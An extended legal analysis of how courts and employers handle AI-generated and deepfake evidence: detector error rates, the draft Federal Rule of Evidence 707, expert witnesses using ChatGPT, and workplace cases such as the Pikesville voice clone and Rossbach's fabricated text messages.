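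*Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) describes how forensic scientists recommend dividing the work between examiner and court. The examiner reports the likelihood ratio. The court decides how likely fakery was before considering that ratio, and how sure it needs to be. The examiner should not estimate that prior probability, because it depends on alibis and motives that an examiner should preferably not know about.

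For a disputed voicemail, an expert might write that the detector's score is about 18 times more probable if software cloned the voice than if the named person spoke. The expert should also state which version of the detector produced the score, how many genuine and cloned voicemails the estimate is based on, and whether those voicemails were in the same language as the disputed one and compressed in the same way. If nobody has tested the detector on such voicemails, the expert should say that the score cannot be interpreted, however high it is.

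The number of genuine files in a detector test matters because a few false alarms can greatly change the likelihood ratio of a flag. Lin and colleagues used 232 images, of which only 32 were genuine. Their figures imply that Reality Defender, the most accurate tool, wrongly flagged four of the genuine images and that a rival, AI or Not, wrongly flagged one. On those counts, a flag from Reality Defender has a likelihood ratio of about 8 and a flag from AI or Not about 28, even though Reality Defender caught more of the fakes. AI or Not's higher ratio is due to just three fewer false alarms, and a test on another 32 genuine images might have reversed the ranking.

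The report should also state exactly what the detector tests for. A detector may flag a real recording only because someone cleaned it up with AI, and it should find no sign of fabrication in a genuine photograph presented with a false date.

### Detector evidence under Rule 702

In federal court, a party offering expert testimony about a detector's result must satisfy Rule 702, which requires the expert to use a reliable method and apply it reliably to the case. *86% fake*, an article by the law firm Kennedys, calls this a high bar that AI tools do not always clear. None of the rulings on disputed recordings described so far decided whether a detector's score meets Rule 702.

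Judges normally ask about a method's known error rate, but a detector's advertised accuracy is often the wrong answer. Lin and colleagues report that several companies claim accuracy above 98% or 99%, while four of the tools they tested scored below 65%. In *Research reveals major vulnerabilities in deepfake detectors*, CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, identifies 18 factors that affect accuracy. A judge should therefore ask for the error rate on files like the disputed one, and exclude the score if nobody can supply it.

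Many commercial detectors are also trade secrets. Drug & Device Law (2026), a lawyers' blog, points out that courts can seal records, limit who sees them or inspect them privately when AI developers do not want to reveal how their products work. These measures would help, but the opponent may not need the code, because letting their expert run the same version of the detector on a few hundred files of known origin would often be enough. The vendor would have to keep that version available, which is a reasonable condition for using the detector in court.

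A party may not need a detector. EDRM's *Evidence Sufficient to Demonstrate that Audio Recording Was Not a Deepfake* (2026) reports a ruling on a June 2024 recording that the other side had challenged. The court accepted two sworn declarations that the recording was what it appeared to be, and held that they "plainly" satisfied Rule 901's ordinary test, which is low.

Under the draft Rule 901(c), lawyers would probably offer a detector's flag as evidence of fabrication. A flag alone should rarely be enough. If only 2% of similar recordings are fake, a flag from even the good detector in the example raises the probability of fabrication to only 27%, well short of making it more likely than not. Combined with an alibi or a suspicious gap in the file's history, the same flag could easily be enough.

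### Whether to screen everything

Biometric Update's *Reality Defender deepfake detection flags synthetic media use in legal workflows* reports that Reality Defender is building its detector into a digital forensics product for lawyers, who could then routinely check client communications and witness testimony as they come in.

The best reason to screen every file is that most people will not notice a good fake, so they will not ask for an examination. Detectors can pick up traces that people cannot see. In the experiment by Shykula and colleagues, viewers called one generator's videos fake roughly a quarter of the time, about as often as they did genuine videos, but three of the detectors had AUCs of 80% to 84% on that generator's videos. Screening every file also means that checks are not limited to people whom a lawyer or judge already distrusts.

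*Deepfakes in Court* (2024), an article on how judges should manage suspected AI evidence, describes detection technology as unreliable and biased. *Déjà VAE* (2026) reports false alarms on genuine but degraded photographs, and warns that a false accusation can harm a real person. People with old phones and forwarded files would probably be falsely accused more often than companies with well-kept records.

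When fakes are rare, most of the recordings a detector flags can be genuine. If one recording in 1,000 is fake, the detector in the example will probably catch it, but will also flag about 50 genuine ones. A forger can also buy the same detector, try several versions of a fake and submit one that passes. The Roberta Buffett Institute for Global Affairs reports that people already add noise to fake audio to evade detection. A clean result is then much weaker evidence that a recording is genuine than you would expect from the test figures, and it may persuade a busy lawyer to stop asking questions.

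Screening makes sense if a flag leads only to an easy next step, such as asking for the original file and the name of the person who sent it. Fifty honest people would have to answer that request for each fake caught, which is tolerable in a serious case. It would not be tolerable if each of them had to hire an examiner, or if a jury heard that a detector flagged their recording as fake.

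## Admitting output that everyone agrees came from AI

When a lawyer offers a detector's score as evidence, everyone agrees that software produced it, but they may dispute whether it is right. Authentication does little to resolve that dispute, because a genuine score can still be wrong. Courts face the same question of accuracy when a program matches a face to a police photograph, projects a company's lost profits or compares two works of art for signs of copying.

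Federal judges check the reliability of expert testimony under Rule 702. A proposed Rule 707 would apply the same check to AI output offered as evidence without an expert witness.

### How judges screen experts

Under Rule 702, a witness qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education may give an expert opinion. The party calling the witness must persuade the judge that the opinion more likely than not meets each of four requirements: it helps the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. Furman explains that a 2023 amendment added the "more likely than not" standard to the text because many courts had been leaving these requirements for the jury to weigh instead of deciding them before admitting the opinion.

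The Supreme Court made judges responsible for this screening in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). It suggested asking whether the method can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer-reviewed and published, how often it goes wrong, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant field accepts it. Judges apply these Daubert factors flexibly, so they can admit a new method that few specialists have adopted if good tests support it.

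Suppose a face examiner testifies that the man in a blurred shop video is the defendant. The defence can ask how often this examiner is right about blurred faces. If nobody has tested that, the judge may exclude the opinion.

### The same answer without an expert

Suppose instead that a police clerk feeds a frame of the video into a face recognition program and prints the name it returns. The clerk does not know how the program works. Furman describes such a witness as someone who merely "pressed the button". The clerk can still authenticate the printout by testifying that it came from the program, and a written certificate under Rule 902(13) could replace that testimony.

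Even when everyone agrees that a facial recognition program produced a match, the match may be wrong. If the program searches a million photographs for a thief and wrongly matches one stranger in every 100,000, it will return about ten strangers. Even if the thief's photograph is in the collection and the program finds it, without other evidence each person on the list has only about a one in eleven chance of being the thief. Jurors who hear only that the program found a match would not know this.

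Existing rules fit the problem poorly. Furman thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply, because it exists to secure cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. Rule 701 stops ordinary witnesses from giving opinions that need specialised knowledge, but the clerk is only reporting the program's conclusion. In civil cases, according to the National Law Review, a party offering an AI-generated damages projection usually has to show only that it is relevant and authentic, without a true hearing on its reliability.

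### Two versions of draft Rule 707

The committee published its first draft in August 2025. It considered amending Rule 702 instead, but that rule had just changed, and a passage about machines would have been out of place in a rule that covers every kind of expert. The committee rewrote the draft in May 2026, after the public comments.

| | August 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert | Products of artificial intelligence offered without an expert |
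| Test | Refers the reader to Rule 702's four requirements | Writes out the same four requirements |
| Expert | Not required | Ordinarily required to establish reliability |
| Notice to the other side | Mentioned only in the explanatory note | Required by the rule |
| Exempt | Output of "simple scientific instruments" | Facts a judge may accept without proof |

Both versions cover only output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. For example, they would cover a program's finding that two signatures match, but not an automatic reply to an email.

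The main change concerns when a party offering AI output needs an expert. Capra gave the committee three options: require an expert to persuade the judge, require one except in unusual cases, or require one before both the judge and the jury. Members preferred the second. The party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system produced the output reliably, but "in exceptional circumstances" the judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation studies. Andrea Roth, a law professor who has advised on the draft, assumes that an expert could give this explanation in an affidavit, as experts sometimes do in Daubert hearings.

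Under the committee's choice, once an expert has satisfied the judge, the party could show the jury the output without calling the expert, leaving the opponent with nobody to cross-examine about it. The opponent could still call its own expert, or show that the program gave a different answer on another run. The draft note also suggests that judges tell jurors not to assume evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. Such a general warning might help no more than Clark and Lewandowsky's general warning about deepfakes did. It would be more useful to tell jurors how often the program is wrong in similar cases.

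The party offering the output would have to give reasonable notice so that the other side has a fair chance to respond. Roth wants an exception for good cause, because a defendant may not discover the need for an expert until the trial has started. The draft rule on deepfakes already lets a judge excuse late notice from someone attacking a recording, and it would be odd to deny the same latitude to someone relying on a program.

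### What a judge would check

The note to the revised draft suggests five lines of inquiry, which adapt the questions judges ask about human experts.

The judge would first examine what went into the system, including whether its training data represents the people involved in the case. A face recognition program trained mostly on photographs of young adults may do badly on a 75-year-old man, even if its average accuracy is high.

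The judge would also ask whether anyone has validated the system in similar conditions. Tests on passport photographs are weak evidence of how well it handles a dark frame from a ceiling camera. A perfect score on 100 test cases does not rule out an error rate of 3%, because a program with that rate would still make no mistakes about once in twenty attempts at such a test. If the program searches a large collection of photographs, even a much lower error rate could produce many false matches.

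Another question is what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether someone else could reproduce or audit the result. Chatbot output is especially hard to reproduce because chatbots choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently an hour later. The vendor may also have replaced the model by trial. A party that plans to rely on such a system should save the exact prompt, the model version and every answer, including the unhelpful ones.

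Because a developer has an interest in favourable results, the judge would next consider whether outsiders have tested the system and whether they and the opposing party can get access to it, for example through a research licence.

Finally, the judge would ask whether the opponent has received enough information about how and why the process works, comparable to what a human expert would have to disclose. At a January 29 hearing on the draft, recorded in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026), a witness pointed out that many products use ChatGPT behind the scenes. The witness asked whether OpenAI would have to hand over its training materials or source code in a dispute about someone else's software.

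The note does not settle that question. As with commercial detectors, letting the opponent's expert test the program would often make the code unnecessary.

### When nobody can explain the result

When nobody can explain a system's result, according to the note, the judge should usually find that the party offering it has not shown that the method is reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by proving that its error rate is low, for example with validation studies.

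This situation is normal for much AI evidence, although the note treats it as a special difficulty that arises "because the machine has developed the ability to program itself". Developers of a modern face recognition program choose a training method, which then adjusts millions of numbers until the program does well on its training pictures. Nobody writes a rule for recognising a face, and nobody can fully work one out from the numbers afterwards. For these systems, the exception for well-tested programs would therefore matter more than the general rule.

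There is a good argument for relying on error rates, since people cannot fully explain how they recognise a face either, and a wrong answer can come with a fluent explanation. But an error rate is an average over many cases, so it cannot show that the program matched two men in this case because they wore similar hats. An explanation might show this, and so might an experiment in which the opposing party crops out the hats and runs the program again. The opposing party's access to the program is therefore even more important when nobody can explain how the program works.

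The committee has tightened this passage. Under the version quoted in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), a party did not necessarily need an expert to show how the machine was trained. The 2026 version adds the words "through an expert". But another part of the same note still allows validation tests and objective studies to replace the expert in rare cases. It is unclear whether this exception would apply to a system that nobody can explain, and the committee should clarify this if it revives the draft.

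### Comments on the draft

The committee held two hearings and received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the August draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. Lawyers at the first hearing were sceptical, according to Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers' Scrutiny* (2026).

Most commenters thought "machine-generated" covered too much. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, said the term would cover "every type of machine imaginable", including household appliances and mobile phones that courts already accept as reliable. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the association also worried about location data and surveillance footage. An injured driver could have needed an expert to introduce a speed reading that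 nobody seriously doubted.

The new wording deals with much of this objection but raises other problems. The revised draft borrows its definition of artificial intelligence from a 2020 Act of Congress, which describes it as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. A satnav that predicts an arrival time seems to fit. The draft also drops the exemption for simple instruments, so parties relying on familiar technology would instead ask for judicial notice, by which a judge accepts a fact that nobody could reasonably dispute. Courts already take judicial notice of distances from Google Maps.

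Shapiro, for the Justice Department, objected at the May meeting that many technologies commonly used in court combine AI with other methods, which makes it hard to know when the rule would apply. She also thought judicial notice was too subjective to protect established tools. The department would prefer no Rule 707 at all. It believes that judges can already use their general control over trials to require an expert, and that courts have not yet seen parties offer AI evidence without one.

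Federal defenders disagreed. Nicole Owens, a public defender from Idaho, said her colleagues were already seeing such evidence. The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association also thought the problem had arrived, especially in criminal cases. Owens gave the example of Cellebrite, whose software police use to extract data from phones. A straightforward copy of a phone's messages may not need an expert. But if someone then feeds those messages into an AI tool that infers who is connected to whom, the inference is analysis that an expert would normally provide.

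The distinction also addresses part of the department's worry about mixed technologies. A judge needs to decide only whether the particular output copies information or draws a conclusion from it, not whether the whole product counts as AI. Some cases would still be difficult. A phone camera that rebuilds a blurred number plate appears to be copying, but may be inferring the missing letters.

The Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns for free markets and limited government, criticized the August draft for a different reason. Its *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) calls the aim of keeping out unreliable AI evidence laudable but argues that the draft would let in more of it. Others likewise feared that the rule would let parties offer AI output without an expert.

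Whether they are right depends on what judges do now. A rule that sets out how to admit a program's conclusion without an expert makes admission easier if judges normally refuse such conclusions unless an expert defends them, and harder if they normally admit them through a witness like the police clerk. Roth told the committee that a judge can admit Cellebrite's analysis through an ordinary witness with no Rule 702 scrutiny, which she considers untenable. The revised draft is safer than the August one on either view, because it makes the expert the normal requirement. However, a small business that could afford a forecasting program but not a specialist to defend it might have to do without the forecast in court.

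Another objection was that Rule 702's language suits people, not machines. The record of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' January 15 hearing includes testimony in favor of separate standards for "machine opinions". For example, a human expert can describe the facts behind an opinion, but a program's answer may depend on millions of training examples that nobody has read. However, Rule 702 already applies if an expert presents the output, so under separate standards the same conclusion would have to meet two tests. The committee kept one set of requirements and used the note to explain what they mean for machines, which seems more workable.

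### The rule that already asks for accuracy

One existing provision, Rule 901(b)(9), lets a party authenticate an item by showing that the process behind it works accurately. Law professor Edward Imwinkelried wants it repealed because it puts a question about reliability into a rule about authenticity, which has a low standard of proof. Capra agreed that it is an odd fit but feared that repeal would cause trouble for simple devices such as electric scales and blood pressure machines.

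A 2026 essay in the Texas Law Review, *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, tested that fear by looking for federal opinions that discussed the provision between January 2020 and April 1, 2026. It found 19, of which 12 were civil and seven criminal. Judges found the evidence admissible, or potentially so, in 12. The party offering the evidence relied on Rule 901(b)(9) in only two. Thirteen opinions mentioned the more common alternative, testimony from a witness with knowledge.

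Almost all the cases involved phones, computers, GPS units or similar devices. In *United States v. Gafford*, a witness had used an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, to follow missing mail. The Eighth Circuit found her testimony enough to authenticate the tracking information, even though she did not know how the device worked inside. In *Magee v. Noe*, a Mississippi court was stricter about data on a UPS truck's movements because the accompanying certificates did not address the system's accuracy.

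Only one of the 19 cases involved AI. In *United States v. Gogic*, the government wanted the judge to approve spreadsheets of encrypted messages that had allegedly been decrypted and organised with AI. The judge refused to admit them all in advance because the government's certificate did nothing to establish their "origins or reliability". Capra has suggested that the judge may have confused authenticity with reliability. The confusion was understandable, since the provision requires judges to consider accuracy and no other rule clearly did.

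The search found only one AI case in more than six years, which gives some support to the Justice Department's claim that the problem has not yet arisen. But the search covered only written opinions that cited Rule 901(b)(9). It would have missed a case in which the court admitted a face match on a clerk's testimony and nobody raised the rule.

The essay concludes that repealing Rule 901(b)(9) would probably cause little disruption, but recommends keeping it for now. The August version of Rule 707 would have covered data from ordinary electronic devices, while the revised version covers only AI. Without Rule 901(b)(9), an ordinary witness might therefore be able to present readings from a faulty tracker with no check on their accuracy. According to the draft note, AI output that satisfies Rule 702 or 707 automatically satisfies Rule 901(b)(9), but passing the easier 901(b)(9) test is not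 enough for admission.

### When the expert relies on a chatbot

A 2026 trial in Texas showed that relying on an expert to make AI output safer, as the revised Rule 707 does, can fail badly. A 2020 explosion at Watson Grinding, a factory in Houston, killed three people and destroyed about 200 homes. Homeowners sued the manufacturer 3M, alleging among other things that it had not properly serviced the factory's gas detection system. 3M's expert, Autenrieth, used ChatGPT to write much of his report, according to Koebler's *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (2026).

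During Autenrieth's deposition (questioning under oath before trial), the lawyers paused for three hours while someone gathered his chat logs. The logs ran to 350 pages, according to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026). He had told ChatGPT to show that 3M was "0% at fault" and had asked it "what am I looking at?" after uploading pictures of gas detection equipment.

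CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* reports that the plaintiffs claimed ChatGPT had written more than 80% of a report by 3M's expert. They took the unusual step of calling him to the stand themselves. He admitted that ChatGPT had created most of the report but stood by his credentials, according to Irish Legal News.

The jury found 3M 30% responsible and awarded the plaintiffs $61.5 million. In May, a different Houston jury had cleared 3M over the same explosion, as Martínez reports in *Jury Says 3M Not Liable In Texas Explosion* (2026). That trial had different plaintiffs and may have had different evidence, so comparing the verdicts cannot show how much the chat logs mattered. 3M plans to appeal.

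Rule 707 would not have covered this report even in federal court, because an expert presented it. Rule 702 would have, and the two damaging prompts relate to different parts of it. Asking for a conclusion of no fault before doing the analysis is a bad method, and asking a chatbot to identify the equipment raises doubts about whether the witness was an expert on it. The plaintiffs could prove the expert had used these prompts only because the logs still existed and could be obtained. The New South Wales rules would normally have required the expert to keep the logs.

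A court can admit an expert's testimony even if the expert used a chatbot. Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Experts Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* describes a federal case in New York over an axe whose head was allegedly too weakly attached. The plaintiff's expert thought a pin through the head and handle would have made it safer. After finishing his report, he asked ChatGPT for the best way to attach a hammer head to its handle. The manufacturer argued that this made his opinion unreliable, but the court allowed the testimony.

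The order of events matters because the axe expert had written down an opinion before consulting ChatGPT, so the defence could test that opinion without considering the chatbot. ChatGPT's agreement added very little, since the program had not examined the axe. If the expert had started with the chatbot's answer and looked for reasons to support it, the defence would have had a much stronger objection.

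*How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion* (Dyer, Karim and Park, 2025) reports that courts have responded to experts' careless use of AI with anything from a mild rebuke to complete exclusion of their opinions. The errors include invented references, false credentials and faulty calculations. A lawyer can check a reference or a credential in minutes, but it takes a competent expert to notice that a plausible paragraph about gas detectors is wrong. Lawyers who hire experts should therefore ask about AI use before serving the report.

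### Where the draft stood in late 2026

The committee agreed in May that the revised Rule 707 would need another round of public comment, but postponed it until after hearing from the experts at the Boston symposium in October. The Texas Law Review essay puts the earliest possible effective date at December 2029, though Law360 suggests officials may shelve the project first. The Standing Committee, which must approve any new publication, next meets on January 5, 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Watch-Only Meeting on Court Evidence Rules Set for May*.

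Until a rule takes effect, if a party offers a program's conclusion without an expert, its opponent can still ask the judge to require one. The five questions in the draft note have no legal force, but a lawyer can already ask the other side to answer them. A party that cannot say whether anyone has tested its program on similar material will struggle to explain why a jury should rely on the result.

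## Workplace investigations

A manager who receives a recording of an employee making threats usually has to act within days, with no judge to rule on its authenticity. Employment law often lets the employee challenge the decision afterwards. If the employer honestly believed a fake, the outcome depends on whether the hearing is about the misconduct itself or only about whether the employer had good grounds to believe it happened.

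Many American workers have no such hearing. Most without a union contract or a public job work at will, so an employer can dismiss them for almost any lawful reason, even on the basis of a recording that nobody checked.

### What the employer has to establish

Suppose a bus company receives a recording in which one of its drivers seems to threaten a colleague. A manager believes it and dismisses the driver. Six months later, someone with a grudge admits to cloning the driver's voice.

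If a union contract covers the driver, the company normally needs just cause to dismiss them. The union can take the dispute to an arbitrator, a private decision-maker whom both sides accept. The company must usually prove that the misconduct more likely than not happened, although some arbitrators require stronger proof of dishonesty or crime. The manager's sincere belief that the driver did it is not enough, so the driver should win once the arbitrator learns of the cloning.

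The driver has a good chance even if nobody confesses, as long as the recording is the company's only evidence. Canadian HR Reporter's *Firing of worker for attending anti-mask rally based on flimsy evidence* describes a railway whose only proof was a screenshot from a video. Its investigator had not compared the screenshot with other pictures of the worker or questioned the employee who filmed the rally. By contrast, in a March 2026 American case over an alleged threat, three coworkers supported the accusation and the arbitrator upheld the dismissal (Bloomberg Law, 2026).

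Arbitrators also look at how the employer reached its decision. In April 2026 one ruled against Kaiser Permanente Northwest, which had relied mainly on hearsay from unidentified complainants and had not told a technician exactly what he was accused of (summarised by Bloomberg Law). A credit union lost part of its case even though it proved that an employee had claimed false mileage, because it had decided to dismiss her before the meeting and had ignored her requests for a union representative (Bloomberg Law, 2025).

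Suppose instead that the driver works for a city and can be dismissed only for cause. Under *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the Constitution requires the city to notify the driver of the charge, explain its evidence and let the driver respond before the dismissal. The Supreme Court described this as a check for reasonable grounds, with a fuller hearing to follow. If the city plays the recording to the driver, listens to the answer and still believes the fake, it has probably met the requirement, and the driver would have to expose the fake at the later hearing.

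In Britain, dismissing an employee who did nothing wrong can be legally fair if the employer investigated properly and was deceived by a convincing fake. Under the test from *British Home Stores v Burchell*, the employer must have genuinely believed in the misconduct, on reasonable grounds, after a reasonable investigation. Tribunals allow for differences between reasonable employers and may not substitute their own view.

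This protection has limits. If the driver proves the cloning at an internal appeal, the company cannot reasonably ignore it. The driver can also claim notice pay for breach of contract, in which case the court decides for itself whether the misconduct happened. Mistakes will soon cost employers more. From January 2027 the government is removing the cap on compensation for unfair dismissal and shortening the service an employee needs before claiming, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Generative AI in the Employment Tribunal* (2026).

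An employer can also fail the *Burchell* test with genuine evidence. In *Stuart Lambert v Roof Maker Ltd* (Employment Tribunals, 2026), a rooflight company compared an engineer's timesheets with vehicle trackers and security footage, and found about ten hours that he had apparently claimed but not worked. He explained that he worked through his breaks and added the time at the end of the day, with approval. Authenticating the footage would not have revealed this practice, but his line manager would have confirmed it. The director dismissed him without first asking the manager. Judge Ahmed accepted that the director's belief was honest but found it unreasonable.

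### The Pikesville recording

In January 2024 a recording circulated in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School in Maryland, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. According to Newsday, the speaker complained about Black students and their test-taking abilities. The clip soon reached an Instagram page with about 370,000 followers, The Banner reports. The school investigated, and Eiswert was temporarily out of his job.

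Police concluded that the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, had made the recording with AI. GZERO Media's *Alleged AI crime rocks Maryland high school* reports that they alleged he used the school's internet connection to search for AI tools and sent emails about the recording. Police arrested him on April 25, more than three months after the clip appeared.

The searches and emails are useful evidence because they do not depend on how the voice sounds. An employer can often look for them on its own network without waiting for the police. But a teacher might have an innocent reason to search for voice-cloning software, and someone who forwarded the clip could have been shocked by it. The case against a suspect becomes strong when the timing fits, the account is secure and the person has no good explanation for the searches or emails.

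Prosecutors charged Darien with disrupting the school, theft, stalking and retaliating against a witness, then dropped the last three charges under a plea deal in 2025. Darien entered an Alford plea, accepting that the prosecution had enough evidence to convict him without admitting guilt. Because of the plea, no jury tested the evidence about the recording. Prosecutors asked for six months in jail and the judge imposed four, citing Darien's apology, according to KVIA. In November 2026 a federal court sentenced Darien in a separate case for sexually exploiting a child (Segelbaum, 2026, *Ex-Pikesville athletic director at center of AI case sentenced*).

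Eiswert told the court at the plea hearing that he was "slowly rebuilding" his career (FOP Lodge 4's *‘Life will never be the same’*). Removing him temporarily was defensible, since the school could not know at first whether he had said those things. But the public can take a principal's absence as confirmation that the recording is real. A school should say plainly that the absence is a precaution and that it does not yet know whether the recording is real.

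The Banner also found that Darien had made at least 29 false claims on four job applications, including some on résumés he sent to the school district. Most employers will see false claims like these far more often than cloned voices, and a call to a former employer may be enough to catch them.

### The text messages in *Rossbach*

An employer may also be the target of fabricated evidence. Rossbach, who worked at Montefiore Medical Center in New York, alleged that her supervisor had sexually harassed her and that the hospital had then retaliated. Her main evidence was an image of text messages that she said he had sent to her iPhone 5.

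*Emoji Version Variations Help Identify Fabricated Evidence* (2021), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes a hospital employee who handed over a phone with a passcode that never worked, so the hospital could not search it for the messages she had offered as evidence. She said she could not take a screenshot because the screen was cracked and had ink bleed, so she had photographed it with a newer phone, an iPhone X.

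The image contradicted that account. It showed no cracks, and the file lacked the metadata of a photograph taken with an iPhone X or any other camera. The hospital's expert also found that the icons, contact details and fonts did not match those on any iPhone, according to Ohio Employer Law Blog (2023).

The image also showed the wrong heart-eyes emoji for an iPhone 5. Judge Cote explained, in a passage quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Plaintiff's Fabrication of Emoji and Text Evidence Leads to Case Dismissal* (2021), that this version of the emoji appears only on iPhones running version 13 or later of Apple's operating system, which an iPhone 5 cannot run. The sender's phone could not explain the difference, because a phone draws emojis in its own software's style.

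The judge dismissed the lawsuit and imposed sanctions of $157,026. In 2023 the appeals court upheld the findings of fabrication and the dismissal, but vacated the sanction on Rossbach's lawyers (eDiscovery Today's *Second Circuit Vacated Sanctions for Attorneys Representing Rossbach* (2023)).

A forger today could avoid the emoji mistake in *Rossbach* by asking an image generator for an old iPhone with a cracked screen, but the locked phone would still be a problem. Real messages should also have left traces on the supervisor's phone, in a backup or in a carrier's records, and an investigator can ask about those without knowing anything about emoji. The case doesn't justify treating harassment complaints as probable forgeries, because someone who really received such messages may well have a broken phone and a poor screenshot.

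### Recent decisions

Employment rulings that depend on AI-made evidence are still hard to find. In February 2026, the barrister Matthew Lee's database of deepfake material in court proceedings of every kind worldwide had only eleven entries, though he knew of others and expected many more (*Introducing the AI Deepfake Database*, 2026). Most of the recent workplace cases involve ordinary alterations or documents of disputed origin, but the methods used to decide them would also work against AI fakes.

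In one Australian case, a carpenter's medical certificate closely matched an earlier one, including the same errors in the clinic's address and an email address that did not exist. His employer contacted the clinic, and the Fair Work Commission later upheld his dismissal, according to Master Electricians Australia's *Fair Work Commission* (2025). Even if a chatbot had corrected the address, it could not have added a matching appointment to the clinic's records.

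Another Australian worker, a window maker, submitted recordings and transcripts of the meeting at which his job ended. The commissioner found that someone had changed them to suit his version and gave them no weight. Tse (2026), in *Aggressive behaviour, fake evidence*, reports that the commissioner relied instead on a letter recording a mutual agreement to part and on evidence about the meeting. The worker accepted that he had said something like "I guess this is the end". HRD's *Fair Work backs employer that fired worker over altered document* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the commission also upheld the dismissal of an insurance worker who had edited a document and then filed it in her case against the firm. She called the edit a reflexive correction.

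A harder case in Britain, the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Alom v Financial Conduct Authority* (2025), concerned a disputed email. In January 2020 a woman at the regulator received a threatening anonymous email hours after an argument with a colleague, Alom. He denied sending it, and a search by the regulator's cyber security team found no evidence that he had. But the email mentioned things that few other people knew, such as his help with her job application, so the investigator concluded that he had written it and the regulator dismissed him.

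The employment tribunal decided that only Alom or the woman herself could have known enough to write the email. It thought she was unlikely to have done so, because the email accused her of cheating in that application and she could have lost her own job as a result. The tribunal also relied on similarities to Alom's writing style and on his first reply, "No thoughts or comments", when the regulator's employee relations team asked whether he had sent the email. It considered this a less than emphatic denial. The appeal tribunal upheld the result.

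The argument from private knowledge is still sound. Style is now much weaker evidence, because anyone who has a few of a colleague's emails can ask a chatbot to imitate their style. Alom had sent this colleague many emails. The lukewarm denial was always weak evidence. The tribunal found it understandable that the investigator had not asked the woman whether she wrote the email herself. An investigator today should ask, tactfully, because a person can convincingly fake a message from someone else in seconds.

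Tribunals have more experience with AI-written testimony. When a Greek-speaking claimant in Britain used ChatGPT to draft a witness statement, the tribunal recalled the claimant to give evidence in Greek through a translator and was satisfied that this tested the evidence properly (Mondaq's *Did the use of ChatGPT AI to draft a witness statement*). Since October 20, 2026, anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a document for Australia's Fair Work Commission has had to disclose it and confirm that witness evidence reflects what the witness knows (Dynamic Business' *AI helped a worker win a landmark case*). An internal investigator can run a test similar to the British tribunal's by asking a witness to tell the story aloud before discussing the written statement.

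### AI-made expense receipts

Receipts are probably the fakes employers see most often, but most of the figures come from companies that sell protection against them. Emburse, which sells expense-management software, announced in June 2026 that four in ten American employees had used AI to generate fake receipts (*Four in Ten U.S. Employees Have Used AI*, 2026). Its British figure, which covers generating or manipulating receipts, was 29% (*Over a Quarter of UK Employees Admit to Using AI*, 2026). Gaetano reports that AI has overtaken templates from dubious websites as the most common way to fake a receipt (*Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars*, 2026).

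Even if Emburse's figure is right, the share of receipts that are fake could be much lower. Suppose 100 employees each submit 50 receipts a year, and 40 of them fake one. Only 40 of the 5,000 receipts, or 0.8%, are fake. If each of the 40 fakes five, the share rises to 4%. Some employees may have faked a receipt to replace one they lost for a meal they did buy, which breaks the rules but is less serious than inventing the meal.

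Matching receipts against company card payments would catch far more fakes than inspecting each receipt more closely. Inspection is unreliable, since the people in Tan and colleagues' experiment rejected about half of the genuine receipts they saw. If an employee paid in cash, the manager can ask the restaurant for its copy or ask who else was at the meal.

### An investigation without a laboratory

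Suppose the bus company could investigate the recording of its driver again, with a human resources officer and no forensic budget. The officer should first separate the driver and the colleague without deciding who is right, for example by changing a shift or putting the driver on paid leave. In *Loudermill*, the Supreme Court suggested suspension with pay for an employer worried about keeping someone at work. The letter explaining the arrangement should describe the allegation as unproven and give a review date. The officer should also save the depot's camera footage and door logs the same day, before the system deletes them.

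Next the officer needs the original recording and the name of whoever made it. If the colleague recorded the threat, the officer can ask to see the file on the phone and anything recorded just before and after it. If the recording arrived in a message, the officer should trace the sender. A Canadian arbitrator admitted an employer's videos partly because the person who made them testified. But Fasken's *Probative Video Evidence* (2025) warns that union objections tend to succeed when an employer cannot support a video's integrity. A private employer usually cannot seize a worker's own phone. A worker who refuses to hand it over may only be protecting private messages, so the officer should offer to look at the file while the worker holds the phone.

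The driver should hear the whole recording and learn when and where the threat was supposedly made, in time to prepare an answer. In *Lambert*, the company showed the engineer its evidence only at the disciplinary hearing, which was one reason the dismissal was unfair. Alom did not receive transcripts of the complainant's interviews, but he had the disputed email and a report explaining the case against him, and the appeal tribunal held that this was enough. The officer should ask where the driver was, who else was there and who might have had recordings of the driver's voice. An innocent person may have little to say about a conversation that never happened, so a vague or awkward answer should not count for much.

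Then the officer can check both accounts against records and witnesses outside the file. The bus's tracker may show that the driver was across town at the time, or a third colleague may have heard the argument. The officer should do this before anyone decides whether to dismiss the driver, and should follow up the driver's explanation as seriously as the accusation. *Lambert* would probably have ended differently if the director had first talked to the line manager for ten minutes.

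If the company is large enough, someone other than the investigator should make the decision, as the British code of practice on discipline recommends. That person should write down what the company believes happened, which evidence supports it, what the driver said in reply and why the company rejected that reply. If new evidence comes up on appeal, the driver should see it too. In *Lambert*, the manager who heard the engineer's appeal relied on a private conversation with another director, which the engineer had no chance to answer.

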